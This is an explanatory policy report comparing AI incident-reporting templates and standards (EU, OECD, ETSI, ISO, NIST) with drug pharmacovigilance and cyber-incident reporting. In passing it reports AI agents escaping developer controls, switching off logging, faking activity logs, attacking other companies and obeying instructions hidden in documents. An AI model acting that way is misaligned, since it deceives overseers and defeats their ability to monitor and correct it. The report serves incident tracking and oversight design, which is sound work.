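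| Cause | Six options, such as "direct cause" and "human error" | Technical factors and other factors, listed separately | Free text, with root causes in the final report | Chain of events first, root causes later |
| Harm | Seven types and five grades | The same seven types, with seven severity factors | Eight options, mostly from the AI Act's definition | Description |
| People affected | Groups, such as children or workers, and numbers (optional) | Who they were, how many, and whether they used the system | Estimated number of users | Victims or affected group |

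The high-risk template handles dates best because it includes the dates of both detection and awareness, which an authority can use to check whether a company met its deadline. On a form like this, OpenAI would have had to state whether it became aware of the Hugging Face breach on 27 June or 16 July. The OECD format has only one date, so it would not show any delay.

Neither EU template clearly connects a product to the AI model inside it. In the high-risk template, "model" appears beside catalogue, serial and batch numbers, so it seems to mean the product model, not the AI model. The maker of a recruitment tool could fill in every field without naming the frontier model behind it. That model's developer would have to name the model, but act legal's nine items do not include the product. If an update made the tool reject applicants unfairly, one report would identify the tool and the other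 the model, and officials would have to find out separately that the two were connected. Adding one field to each template would solve this.

The OECD's fixed options for causes are easy to count but not always well chosen. One of them, "overreliance and intentional misuse", covers both a doctor who trusted a wrong summary and a fraudster who cloned a voice. Dixon and Frase list technical and human factors separately, partly to distinguish intended from unintended harm. The Commission's free text takes longer to analyse, but researchers can later sort it under any taxonomy.

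The harm fields match only in part. "Harm to environment" on the high-risk template matches the OECD's "environmental", but "harm to a person's health" could be either "physical" or "psychological" in the OECD's terms. The OECD's "physical" covers both death and injury, which the Commission separates. An analyst can tell them apart only if the submitter has filled in an optional field on the amount of harm. Dixon and Frase list facts that bear on severity, such as how long the harm lasted and whether people could challenge the system's output, instead of offering a severity scale. Collecting those facts is probably safer than grading severity, since MIT's two reviewers agreed poorly when they graded it.

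The high-risk template's count of "users" could mislead, because the user of a recruitment tool is normally the employer. If the term is read literally, a tool that unfairly rejected 5,000 applicants to one company would have affected one user. Only this template has a field for the other authorities a company has notified and the laws under which it notified them. It also has a field for the authority's own reference number, and one for whether a report is initial, follow-up or final. act legal points out that the general-purpose template lacks a field for the report's status, although developers must file in stages.

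In its draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) says it will align reporting with the OECD's framework "wherever possible". The high-risk template has clear equivalents for three of the OECD's seven mandatory criteria: the description, the submitter and the type of harm. Software could usually fill in the severity as "serious incident", since the template is only for incidents at least that serious. The AI's relation to the event would have to come from the free text, and there is no field for a title or supporting material.

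### Encoding a report in ETSI's container

ETSI, a European standards body, turned the OECD's criteria into an electronic format in March 2026. It calls the project the AI Common Incident Expression.

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) describes a directory of sources of incident information. Each entry gives the name, address and contact details of a database, a specification or another directory. Anyone can host a copy of the directory, and no central office controls it. ETSI took this design from Global CVE, a decentralised system for identifying software vulnerabilities. A regulator could use the directory to find another country's incident database, but would still need a crosswalk to interpret its categories.

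ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) defines a "common container" for incident reports. The container has the OECD's 29 fields plus one for the format version, and eight of the 30 are mandatory. Each record is written in JSON, a plain-text format that pairs names with values, so physical harm appears as `"AICIECCharmType": "physical"`. An accompanying schema lists the permitted values so that software can reject faulty records.

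The hospital and bank from earlier, whose tools run on the same faulty model, show how this works. In this hypothetical encoding, the toolmaker reports the missing allergy and the bank reports the bad loan:

| Field | Toolmaker's report | Bank's report |
|---|---|---|
| Format version (mandatory) | 1.0.1 | 1.0.1 |
| Title (mandatory) | Allergy missing from patient summary | Loan approved in error |
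| Description (mandatory) | Free text | Free text |
| AI's relation to the incident (mandatory) | Contributing factor | Direct cause |
| Submitter (mandatory) | Developer or provider, with contact details | User, with contact details |
| Supporting material (mandatory) | Link to the toolmaker's file | Link to the bank's file |
| Severity (mandatory) | Serious incident | Incident |
| Type of harm (mandatory) | Physical | Economic/property |
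| Product and version (optional) | WardNotes 4.2, running on M7 | LoanCheck 3, running on M-7 |
| Industry (optional) | 8610, the UN code for hospitals | 6419, the UN code for most banks |
| Link to the model (optional) | Obeyed instructions hidden in a document | Blank |

Among the mandatory fields, the reports match only on the format version. A person reading the optional product field would see that both tools run on the same model, but exact text matching would miss this because one company wrote "M7" and the other "M-7". To find the shared fault automatically, regulators would have to make the product field mandatory and agree on a code list for model versions.

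The container also has no field for an incident number, even though Part 1 defines an identifier for that purpose. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had each filed a record of the July breach, officials would have had to put a shared reference under "additional information". ETSI found that people working on AI safety and AI security need different information, and it lists a third part of the standard with a container for security incidents, where the breach would also have belonged.

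The first edition contains mistakes too. The printed schema has missing commas and placeholder web addresses, so software could not use it without corrections. The text allows several types of harm in one report, but the schema accepts only one. The severity options omit "disaster" and list "incident" twice. The list of tasks leaves out content generation, which is what chatbots and summarising tools mostly do. ETSI can easily correct these mistakes, but a regulator should test the format before requiring it.

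### Standards for the words themselves

ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 standard from the international bodies ISO and IEC, defines AI concepts and terms. It is also a European standard. An amendment on generative AI was open for public comment until November 2025. iTeh Standards' *SIST EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023/oprA1:2025* (2025), a catalogue entry for the Slovenian edition, lists the amendment as unpublished.

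Another ISO/IEC project, number 25870, directly concerns incident reports. *ISO/IEC NP 25870*, a notice from Britain's standards body, BSI, called an international standard "crucial and urgent" and proposed a "common reporting framework". The project's current title mentions only "data elements for reporting AI system incidents". *ISO/IEC AWI 25870*, from Serbia's standards institute, ISS, dates the project's registration to 7 July 2025. In June 2026, ISO still listed it at an early stage, with a draft from a working group.

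*Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, Garris's presentation at NIST's May workshop, describes the project as narrow, covering incidents that involve harm under a single ISO definition. An agent that escaped its developer's controls without hurting anyone would apparently fall outside its scope.

European standards bodies are preparing standards that companies can follow to show compliance with the AI Act. ISO/IEC 24970, which covers what events an AI system should log, is being prepared as a European standard. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) lists incident investigation among the standard's main uses, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* showed it at the final-draft stage in September 2026. Consistent logs would help companies fill in the date and cause fields on whichever reporting form they use.

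In the United States, NIST has been trying to settle the basic categories. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that existing federal definitions of an incident do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. Such an agent can do damage using only the permissions its owner gave it.

At the May workshop, Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories. In an "AI cybersecurity incident", someone attacks an AI system, for example by stealing a model. In an "AI-induced incident", the use or failure of an AI system causes harm. An agent that switched off its developer's logging without being attacked or causing harm would fit neither category. The "control incident" that NIST, NSA and CISA defined in October covers this case, but it gives responders a third term with its own test. NIST plans to update its main guide to responding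 to cyber incidents.

NIST is also revising its vocabulary for attacks, and on 9 November it published a draft taxonomy and glossary focused on attacks on AI agents, with comments open until 18 December (NIST, 2026). The draft should help a bank and a hospital use the same terms for hidden instructions in a document, but it would help less with describing an agent that misbehaves when nobody has attacked it.

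### Who writes the standards and who must use them

| Document | Written by | Status | Who must use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | OECD staff, with an expert group | Published February 2025 | Nobody |
| CSET's components | Two researchers | Published January 2025 | Nobody |
| EU template, high-risk systems | European Commission | Draft, September 2025 | Meant for providers, whose duty to report is binding once it applies |
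| EU template, general-purpose models | European Commission | Published November 2025 | Meant for developers of models with systemic risk, whose duty to report is binding |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Joint ISO and IEC committee on AI | Published 2022; amendment pending at last listing | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it |
| ISO/IEC 25870 | The same committee | Early draft, June 2026 | As above |
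| ISO/IEC 24970 | The same committee | Final draft, September 2026 | As above |
| ETSI's AI Common Incident Expression | ETSI's committee on securing AI | First two parts published March 2026 | As above |
| NIST's glossary of attacks | NIST | Draft, November 2026 | Nobody |

National standards bodies send experts to ISO and IEC working groups. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, a group on foundational standards is writing ISO/IEC 25870, and a German committee follows its work.

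The Commission has come closest to adopting a common format, by promising to align its guidance with the OECD's. One of its officials, Irina Orssich, co-chaired the OECD's expert group, as did Elham Tabassi of NIST. Yet the Commission wrote its own templates instead of using the OECD's form. ETSI says only that a common framework is of "some substantial interest" to the Commission. Even following the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), on which the general-purpose template is based, does not conclusively show that a company has complied with the law.

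One objection to relying on standards bodies is that they can be slow. Eleven months after its registration, the "urgent" project on incident reports was still at an early stage. ETSI moved faster but published a schema that does not work as printed. Delay matters most for lists of categories, since a list from 2024 might have no entry for an agent that escapes from a test. Fields such as the date or product name will rarely need updating, so standards bodies could set the fields and let regulators update the permitted answers more often.

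Another concern is that the companies that must report also help write the forms. NIST's published programme for its May workshop listed 18 speakers and panellists. Seven came from companies or industry groups, including Google, Amazon Web Services and the Frontier Model Forum, and none came from a medical, financial or transport regulator. More than 400 people took part, so such regulators may well have been in the audience. Companies know what their logs contain, and a form drafted without them might require information that nobody has. But they also benefit when awkward fields, such as the model's version, stay optional. The OECD's expert group was broader and had contributions from governments, businesses, trade unions and civil society.

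Standards also compete. Raunak and Cihon listed seven resources on AI incidents, including guides from Japan's AI Safety Institute and Carnegie Mellon University. *Thought for the week* (Hengesbaugh, 2026) recommends another, from the Coalition for Secure AI. Many of these advise companies on how to respond to an incident and can coexist with any report format. The standards' definitions are harder to combine. A harmless control incident apparently has no place in the ISO project. In ETSI's container it would be at most a "hazard", and the submitter would still have to select a type of harm.

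Perset and colleagues warned in February 2025 that aligning reporting systems after countries had built them would be "costly and inefficient". Since then the Commission has issued both of its templates, and California, New York and Illinois have passed reporting laws, so some of that cost is now unavoidable. The states' forms will probably be the easiest to align, because New York and Illinois do not start collecting reports until 2027.

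## How medicine agreed on words for adverse events

Drug regulators built their reporting systems long before they aligned them, and aligning them took more than 30 years. Ten countries began to pool reports of harm from medicines in 1968. MedDRA (the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities), which regulators now use to code those reports, came out in March 1999. By then, regulators had agreed on definitions, deadlines and the fields of a report.

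### What regulators shared before the dictionary

Disasters prompted the first drug safety laws. More than 100 people in the United States died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine its maker had not tested for safety, and in 1938 Congress began to require evidence of safety before a drug could be sold. According to *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025), drug companies' duty to report adverse reactions dates from a 1962 law. In 1963 the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), called for the systematic collection of information on serious reactions. According to WHO's *Networks*, this led to the Programme for International Drug Monitoring, which started in 1968 with 10 countries and now has over 170 full and associate members.

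Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *The WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring* explains that the programme exists to reveal patterns that no country could see in its own reports. The Swedish centre has run the programme since 1978. If a drug damages the liver of one patient in 50,000, a country with 100,000 users would expect two cases, while ten such countries together would expect 20.

The programme's list of terms was WHO-ART, the WHO's Adverse Reaction Terminology. By 2004 it held roughly 1,860 terms in 32 broad classes, according to *A case report* (Alecu, Bousquet and Jaulent, 2008). The FDA had its own list, COSTART (Coding Symbols for a Thesaurus of Adverse Reaction Terms), and Japan had J-ART. Drug companies then made private variations of COSTART and WHO-ART for their trials, according to *Medical Coding Dictionary Management Maintenance* (2024), a guide from the Society for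 Clinical Data Management.

In the 1990s, regulators and drug companies from the EU, Japan and the United States took up the problem together in a new body, the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH). The ICH agreements that matter most here are code-named E2A and E2B.

| Date | Step | What it settled |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | WHO programme starts | Where countries pool their reports |
| October 1994 | ICH agrees E2A | Definitions and deadlines for medicines still under test |
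| 1997 | ICH agrees E2B | The fields of an electronic report on one patient |
| March 1999 | First release of MedDRA by its maintainer | One dictionary for coding the reports |
| November 2003 | ICH agrees E2D | Definitions and deadlines for medicines already on sale |

The three regions endorsed the final text of E2A 15 months after FDA published a draft in July 1993. They could move quickly because more than 30 national centres in the WHO programme had already agreed on the basic definitions. Many companies and regulators also accepted a common paper form, CIOMS I, developed by an international council of medical organisations.

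Before 1999, regulators could exchange reports on individual patients, use the same definitions and set the same reporting deadlines. They could not easily count the same reaction across their databases, because one might record it under a WHO-ART term and another under a COSTART term. But the WHO programme always used some common terms, so its history does not show that countries can pool reports without a shared list.

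Agreement on words did not change the law either. FDA's *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995), the American edition of E2A, stated in a footnote that its deadlines and definitions differed from those in US regulations. Companies had to follow the existing regulations until the FDA revised them. The AI offices in Brussels and Sacramento would face the same gap between the agreed definition and the law if they endorsed a common definition today.

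E2B contains two fields that the AI formats could adopt. One records the reaction in the reporter's own words, beside the coded term, so that a later analyst can recode the case. The other is a worldwide case number that stays with a report as companies and agencies pass it on, which helps them recognise duplicates. ETSI's container lacks such a number.

### Events and reactions, serious and severe

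Under E2A, an adverse event is any unwanted medical occurrence in a person who has received a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. An adverse reaction is a harmful and unintended response to the medicine, meaning that a causal link is at least a reasonable possibility. If a volunteer in a drug trial trips and breaks a wrist, that is an adverse event, and it may also be an adverse reaction if the drug is known to make people dizzy.

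The distinction lets a nurse record the broken wrist without deciding what caused it, and someone with more information can assess the cause later. Most definitions of an AI incident combine the two steps, so a person who is unsure whether the AI contributed may not report the event at all.

However, AI regulators could not simply copy the broad category. A trial has a limited number of participants under medical observation, while a chatbot may have hundreds of millions of users, some of whom fall ill or lose money every day for unrelated reasons. Medicine faces the same difficulty once a drug is on sale. In practice, doctors then report the cases they suspect the drug caused, and under the guideline such a report usually implies a causal link.

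ICH left some terms unstandardized. Assessors used many scales for causation, with grades such as "probably", "possibly" and "likely" related, and E2A acknowledged that no standard international set existed. ICH needed only one threshold for deciding which cases to report, a reasonable suspicion that the drug had caused the event. E2A also recommended dropping the term "side effect", because people had used it for good effects as well as bad ones.

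Even "adverse reaction" kept two meanings. For a medicine under test, it covers harmful responses at any dose, because nobody yet knows the right dose. For a medicine on sale, E2A quoted a 1972 WHO definition that covers only responses at doses normally used, so a harmful response to an overdose could count under the first definition but not the second.

The other important pair is "serious" and "severe", which E2A defines separately because they are easy to confuse. Severity is the intensity of an event. Seriousness depends on the event's outcome and determines whether a company must report it. An event is serious if the patient dies, is at risk of death at the time of the event, goes into hospital or has to stay longer, or suffers lasting or significant disability, or if the result is a birth defect.

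| | Serious | Not serious |
|---|---|---|
| **Severe** | A massive heart attack that kills the patient | A severe headache that passes at home |
| **Mild** | A mild heart attack that puts the patient in hospital | A faint rash |

A question such as "was the patient admitted to hospital?" usually has a definite answer, unlike "how bad was it?" When MIT's two reviewers graded the severity of AI incidents, their agreement score (kappa) was only 0.31. AI regulators could write similar outcome tests for other fields, such as whether a service was down for more than a day or whether a person lost a home.

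E2A left some room for judgement about which events are serious. An event that endangers a patient, or that needs treatment to prevent a worse outcome, should usually count as serious even if the patient never reaches hospital. But "life-threatening" does not cover an event that might have killed someone if it had been more severe. By that standard, many near misses in AI would not be serious.

A reaction must be both serious and unexpected to require a rapid report. It is unexpected if its nature or severity does not match the company's existing documents on the drug. For example, if those documents mention acute kidney failure, a first case of interstitial nephritis, a more specific kidney disease, is still unexpected. Companies must report fatal or life-threatening cases from trials to regulators within 7 days and send a fuller report within 8 more. They have 15 days to report other serious,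 unexpected reactions.

An AI developer's published description of a model could serve as the reference document. But a developer could then list every conceivable failure in advance to avoid having to report any of them quickly. E2A limits this problem for drugs because companies are also expected to tell regulators quickly if a known serious reaction becomes more frequent. A similar rule would work for AI only if somebody measured how often each failure occurred.

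The reporting deadline starts running once a company has four things: an identifiable patient, a suspect medicine, an identifiable source and a qualifying event. The company can supply other details later. Hugging Face's disclosure of the July 2026 breach would have met every condition except naming the suspect product.

### One complaint at five levels

Suppose a patient taking a new arthritis drug writes to the manufacturer that a blood test has found "hep B". A trained coder looks for the closest match in MedDRA. The dictionary then places the case at five levels, from the narrowest to the broadest:

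| Level | Term for this complaint | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest level term | Hepatitis B | Matches what people write in reports |
| Preferred term | Hepatitis B | Names one medical concept, usually the unit of analysis |
| High level term | Hepatic viral infections | Groups related concepts |
| High level group term | Hepatic and hepatobiliary disorders | Groups the groups |
| System organ class | Hepatobiliary disorders | Gives the broadest overview |

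The upper four terms come from an example in *Ontological and Non-Ontological Resources for Associating Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities Terms*. In this example, the lowest two levels happen to have the same term. The lowest level is more useful when people describe one thing in several ways. For example, "feeling queasy" leads to the preferred term "Nausea". *Harmonisation of large-scale, heterogeneous individual participant adverse event data from randomised trials* counted 77,248 lowest level terms, each linked to only one preferred term. The coder chooses the lowest level term, and software can fill in the levels above it.

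Hepatitis B is both a liver disease and an infection, so MedDRA also places it under "Infections and infestations" and designates one of the two classes as primary. An analyst who searches either class will find the case, and one who counts cases by primary class will count it only once. AI taxonomies could adopt the same rule for events that fit two categories, such as mistaken identity and unauthorised payment.

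The dictionary's classes cover more than parts of the body. Australia's medicines regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), lists 27, including "Social circumstances" and "Product issues", and there are also terms for medication errors and device malfunctions. The dictionary therefore covers many things that no company has to report urgently. Reporting duties are set out in separate laws and guidelines, so adding a term creates no duty. This makes the dictionary much easier to keep up to date than a statutory definition.

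ICH owns MedDRA, and a committee oversees the separate Maintenance and Support Services Organization that maintains it. O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle, who all work for that organisation, describe the arrangements in *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19* (2025). Any user can propose a change, and medical officers, including an international panel, review it. A new version appears in English each March and September, with translations two weeks later. MedDRA is free for regulators, academics and healthcare providers, while companies pay a subscription that rises with their turnover.

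Version 23.0 of the vocabulary came out on 1 March 2020 with no terms for COVID-19. The maintainers released 68 new terms seven weeks later, on 19 April, outside their normal schedule. That was fast for a standard in 24 languages, but the virus had already spread around the world by then. They added 61 more terms in September, and later versions included terms for long COVID and vaccines.

*The medical dictionary for regulatory activities (MedDRA)* (1999) lists WHO-ART, COSTART and two versions of the International Classification of Diseases among MedDRA's sources. Regulators who had used one of these older lists could therefore find much of it in MedDRA.

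### How a signal emerges from reports

In drug regulation, a signal is a pattern in reports that suggests a new or changed risk. It is a reason to investigate and does not prove that a drug is dangerous. Doctors can spot signals by reading cases, but finding them in large databases also requires arithmetic.

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is among the simplest methods. An analyst sorts every report in the database into a table with four cells:

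| | Reports of hepatitis | All other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new arthritis drug | *a* = 8 | *b* = 392 | 400 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 500 | *d* = 99,500 | 100,000 |

The ratio compares the share of hepatitis in the two rows:

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)]

In this hypothetical database, hepatitis makes up 8 of 400 reports on the new drug, or 2%, and 500 of 100,000 reports on other drugs, or 0.5%, so the PRR is 4. Under a common rule, a signal requires a PRR of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. *Evaluation of pitolisant, sodium oxybate, solriamfetol, and modafinil* applies this rule to FDA data on narcolepsy drugs. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from what chance would produce. Here it is about 18, so the drug meets all three criteria.

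The analyst did not need to know how many people took the drug, so the method suits databases of voluntary reports. It could also suit AI, since developers seldom publish how often people use each model for each purpose.

But the result depends heavily on the categories. Suppose coders had split the eight cases evenly among four near-synonyms, "Hepatitis", "Hepatitis acute", "Hepatitis toxic" and "Liver injury", and had split the reports on other drugs the same way. Each term would then have two reports on the new drug and 125 on the others. The ratio would still be 4 for every term, but no term would reach the minimum of three reports, so the signal would disappear.

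Very broad categories can hide it too. If an analyst adds other liver and digestive complaints, which occur at the usual rate among users of the new drug, the hepatitis cases become a small part of a large total:

| Category | New drug | Other drugs | PRR | Signal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four narrow terms | 2 of 400 | 125 of 100,000 | 4.0 | No, too few reports |
| The four terms together | 8 of 400 | 500 of 100,000 | 4.0 | Yes |
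| All liver and digestive complaints | 28 of 400 | 5,500 of 100,000 | 1.3 | No, ratio too low |

An AI regulator could miss a signal in the same way if eight reports of agents obeying hidden instructions were split among "prompt injection", "data leak", "unauthorised action" and "security failure".

### Whether the larger dictionary helped

Moving to MedDRA gave analysts more detail but also more ways to split a signal across terms. Alecu and colleagues explain that precise coding requires many terms, while statistical analysis requires a structure that groups similar ones. A MedDRA search category for haemorrhage contained 346 terms, only 55 of which were also in WHO-ART.

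WHO-ART had the opposite weakness, because about two-thirds of its preferred terms had no intermediate group above them. Analysts combining related reactions could use groups averaging four terms or whole organ classes averaging 58, with little in between. *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials* (Schroll, Maund and Gøtzsche, 2012) reviewed the research on coding and found that the choice of dictionary could greatly affect the summary of a product's harms. It also concluded that MedDRA's finer divisions seemed to have made adverse events harder to detect statistically.

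The direct evidence on grouping favours categories of medium breadth. In *Influence of the MedDRA registered hierarchy on pharmacovigilance data mining results*, Pearson, Hauben and colleagues (2009) searched the FDA's reports from 2001 to 2005 for signals about 26 drugs. They ran three statistical methods at three levels: single preferred terms, high level terms, and Standardised MedDRA Queries, which are lists of terms compiled by experts, each for one medical condition. They then counted the signals for reactions that were missing from the drug's original US label but had some support in published research.

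With every method, the share of such signals was lowest for single terms, higher for high level terms and highest for the expert queries. A larger share does not necessarily mean a larger number, and signals from broad groups are vaguer, so someone still has to check which terms in the group produced each one. Even so, the result suggests that a detailed dictionary is most useful when analysts also have good ways of combining its terms.

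Regulators have kept creating new ways to group terms. FDA staff who review new drugs created their own groups because the existing ones did not meet their needs, according to *The Development and Use of Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries*. For example, a search for abdominal pain had to combine preferred terms from at least two high level terms, which also contained "Breath odour" and "Hiccups". *MedDRA Labeling Groupings to Improve Safety Communication in Product Labels* proposes another set of groups, made up of near-synonyms, so that the labels doctors read do not list one reaction under several names.

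So the regulators agreed on the smallest units but kept grouping them differently for different purposes. A crosswalk between separate vocabularies would have been a weaker solution. In *Using SNOMED CT in combination with MedDRA*, Bodenreider tried to map MedDRA automatically to SNOMED CT, a much larger medical vocabulary. Only 58% of MedDRA's preferred terms had a match, even though both vocabularies were mature and described the same human body.

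Researchers can also recode old data. *Harmonisation of large-scale, heterogeneous individual participant adverse event data from randomised trials* collected records from trials of statins, the cholesterol drugs. The trials had used many different coding formats, so it converted the events into a single dictionary based on MedDRA to compare them. This required the records of individual participants, because published totals would not have been enough.

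### Coding errors and missing reports

There is little evidence that coders apply MedDRA and its predecessors consistently. Schroll and colleagues found 520 studies on the coding of adverse events in trials, of which 12 met their criteria. Only one of the 12 measured how often two coders differed, and they differed on 12% of the codes. Separately, independent physicians found that 8% of codes deviated from the original description.

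These figures compare well with the agreement scores for AI incidents. With thousands of terms available, two people would seldom choose the same one by chance, so 88% agreement implies a kappa not far below 0.88. But one study is not conclusive, and errors matter most when there are few reports. If 8% of codes are wrong and the errors are independent, a cluster of exactly three reports has a 22% chance of containing at least one error, which could take it below the minimum.

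Some of the variation arises before a coder sees the report, because health professionals can describe the same kind of reaction in very different ways. In *Language does not come "in boxes"*, Inácio, Airaksinen and Cavaco (2018) compared reports written in European Portuguese with their MedDRA codes, and they warn that these differences in wording can weaken a signal.

Missing reports are a larger problem. Gailmard and colleagues note that voluntary systems may suffer from under-reporting and incomplete information even when they protect the people who report. Whether this distorts a PRR depends on which reports are missing. If doctors reported all events a quarter as often, the earlier table would show 2 cases among 100 reports on the new drug and 125 among 25,000 on other drugs. The ratio would still be 4, but two reports would again be too few.

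Uneven reporting is a bigger problem. If a newspaper story about the arthritis drug prompted doctors to report twice as many of its hepatitis cases, the drug would have 16 hepatitis reports out of 408. Its PRR would rise from 4 to almost 8, although the drug was no more dangerous. AI incident reports are very prone to this effect because a few well-known companies receive most of the press coverage.

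### Device reports and AI faults

AI in hospitals usually counts as a device, not a medicine, and devices have a separate vocabulary. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) publishes sets of codes for use in reports. They cover what went wrong with the device, how the manufacturer investigated, what it found, the patient's symptoms, the effect on the patient's health and the component involved.

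The codes therefore record failure and harm separately, which several AI taxonomies do not. When the hospital's summarising tool omits an allergy, its manufacturer could report an incorrect output as the device problem, an allergic reaction as the clinical sign and a hospital stay as the effect. The component codes name kinds of part, such as software, so they would not show which frontier model the tool ran on.

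In the United States, manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain device problems to the FDA, and clinicians and patients may report them voluntarily. This works reasonably well for a pump that stops or a screen that goes blank, but an AI tool that fails may give a plausible wrong answer. If it misses a tumour and the radiologist does too, the radiologist has nothing to report until the patient comes back ill, and by then the miss may look like an ordinary human error.

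A fall in accuracy, as with the faulty tumour-detection tool, is even harder to detect from individual reports. A hospital would find it only by comparing results before and after it installed the tool. Recalls also tend to come late. Of 903 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised, 43 had been recalled, after a median of 458 days. A frontier developer may replace its model several times in that period.

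The FDA kept reports on drugs, vaccines and devices in separate databases for decades. On 11 March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System and moved its drug reports there. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* reported that the system would also take in vaccine reports immediately and device reports from May. A single system should make it easier to find cases in which a drug and a device both played a part. It does not by itself translate MedDRA terms into IMDRF codes or add the name of an AI model missing from the original report.

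### An adverse event system for AI

Gailmard and colleagues at Stanford University propose that the United States build a system of this kind for AI. They argue that regulators know too little about what goes wrong in real use because developers hold most of the evidence, and that reports of actual events would help regulators separate real dangers from speculation. They examined 21 studies of existing reporting systems and the design of 11 systems in health, transport and digital security.

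Gailmard and colleagues mainly recommend that core AI developers be required at first to report only a narrow set of severe events, such as safety-critical failures, security breaches and "emergent malicious behavior". Users and companies that build on the models could report less serious harm voluntarily. Lawmakers would review the list regularly, as California has done with its law on data breaches. They fear that a broad duty at the start would overwhelm officials with poor reports and discourage companies from taking part.

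Medical practice only partly supports narrow reporting. Rapid reports are limited to serious and unexpected reactions, but trials also produce a much broader record of adverse events, which analysts can return to when they suspect a new danger. A narrow reporting system for AI would need some equivalent, perhaps a duty on developers to keep records of lesser events even if they do not report them.

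The categories also need work. "Security breaches" would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. "Emergent malicious behavior" is harder to apply because it seems to require judging an agent's motives, like the deception clause in California's law. Drug regulators chose outcomes that a hospital could check, and a test based on an agent's observable actions would be closer to that approach.

Gailmard and colleagues propose sending reports through existing systems where possible. For example, an AI failure in a medical device would go to the FDA, with a flag if it concerned other agencies. A central office or joint team could coordinate the agencies. The company that made the hospital's tool would then not have to file a second report. The flag would work only if the FDA knew which other regulators oversee products that use the same model, and its current device codes do not include that information.

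To encourage candour, companies that reported promptly would be protected from punishment unless they had been wilfully negligent. They could also receive benefits such as industry-wide data to compare with data on their own products. Researchers would have access to the reports. In medicine, a partnership of academics and regulators called RADAR, which began in 1998, identified some reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants faster than the FDA did alone.

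A count of reports is little guide to risk without data on how often people use a system, and people can report only what they recognise. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) partly addresses the first problem because it needs no usage data. It compares the share of one system's reports that fall into a given category with the same share for other systems, so every report would need a reliable model name and a common category.

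### Stable bodies and changing models

A PRR also requires a comparison group. A drug database contains thousands of medicines, most of which do not cause the reaction in question, but a handful of frontier models are behind a large share of AI products. If all these models obeyed instructions hidden in documents at about the same rate, each would have a PRR close to 1, and the fault would not stand out however many people it harmed.

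A drug's active ingredient stays the same from year to year, and hepatitis in 2026 is recognisably the same illness as in 1968, so reports on a drug accumulate. An AI model can change within months, as Anthropic's Mythos did when it went from version 5 to 5.2 between June and November 2026. If analysts treat every version as a new product, eight reports spread over four versions leave two for each, and the signal disappears, as it did with the four synonyms. If they treat all versions as one product, a fault that the developer has already corrected will seem to continue. It is probably best to record the exact version and let analysts combine versions afterwards, as they combine preferred terms.

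The person reporting an adverse event usually knows which medicine the patient took, because the name is on the packet. But the FDA's drug reports contain names as free text, so analysts have had to match the many spellings to active ingredients. AI products often have no label naming the model they use.

Users who report AI incidents lack the common vocabulary that doctors and pharmacists learn in training, and may write only that a chatbot "went strange." Medicine already handles a similar problem. Patients also report reactions to medicines in everyday words, and trained coders translate these into standard terms. AI regulators could employ such coders from the start.

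OpenAI's agents faked part of their activity logs, whereas drugs don't interfere with the records of their effects. There is also no normal background rate of agents escaping from tests and attacking other companies, so waiting for a third report before investigating would make no sense. E2A's rule on individual cases is a better model for such events than the PRR, because a single serious and unexpected reaction starts the reporting deadline if there is a reasonable suspicion that the drug caused it.

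## How banking, cybersecurity and transport regulators reconcile their reports

After a cyberattack, a bank may have to report to several agencies in the same country, each with its own deadline and its own definition of a reportable incident. A suspected drug reaction, by contrast, usually ends up with one regulator in each country. Regulators have been trying for years to reconcile incident reports, using a model definition in the US, a proposed reporting portal in the EU, a lexicon and later a list of fields in finance, and a common report format and categories in aviation.

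### Washington's model definition

Congress addressed the problem in March 2022 with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). The act required CISA to write a reporting rule for organisations such as power companies and hospitals. It also set up a council under CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), to reconcile existing rules. DHS reported the results in September 2023. According to Skadden's *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (2023), 22 agencies administered 45 reporting requirements, and seven more were under consideration.

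DHS recommended a model definition of a reportable incident, a common form and, for most incidents, a 72-hour deadline. The model definition covered incidents that a company was still investigating but excluded breaches of adequately encrypted data. Federal News Network reported that agencies could adopt some or all of it.

Less than seven months later, CISA proposed a CIRCIA rule with a different definition. Under the proposal, an incident must have caused a substantial impact, and an imminent risk of one would not be enough (CISA, 2024). Suppose a water company finds an intruder in its network but cannot yet tell whether he reached the pump controls. Under the model definition it would report while it investigated, but under CISA's proposal it might not have to. CISA had little choice, because CIRCIA itself excludes events that merely threaten harm.

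The model has had little visible effect since then. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, noted that DHS had not reported by May 2026 what became of its recommendations. An informal forum where agencies discussed common rules has been inactive since late 2024. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) lists 117 federal cybersecurity regulations, of which 48, from 27 agencies, require incident reports. GAO and DHS counted differently, so the rise from 45 to 48 may not be real, but there is no sign of a fall. GAO also warns that sorting the regulations took judgement, so others might not reproduce its results exactly.

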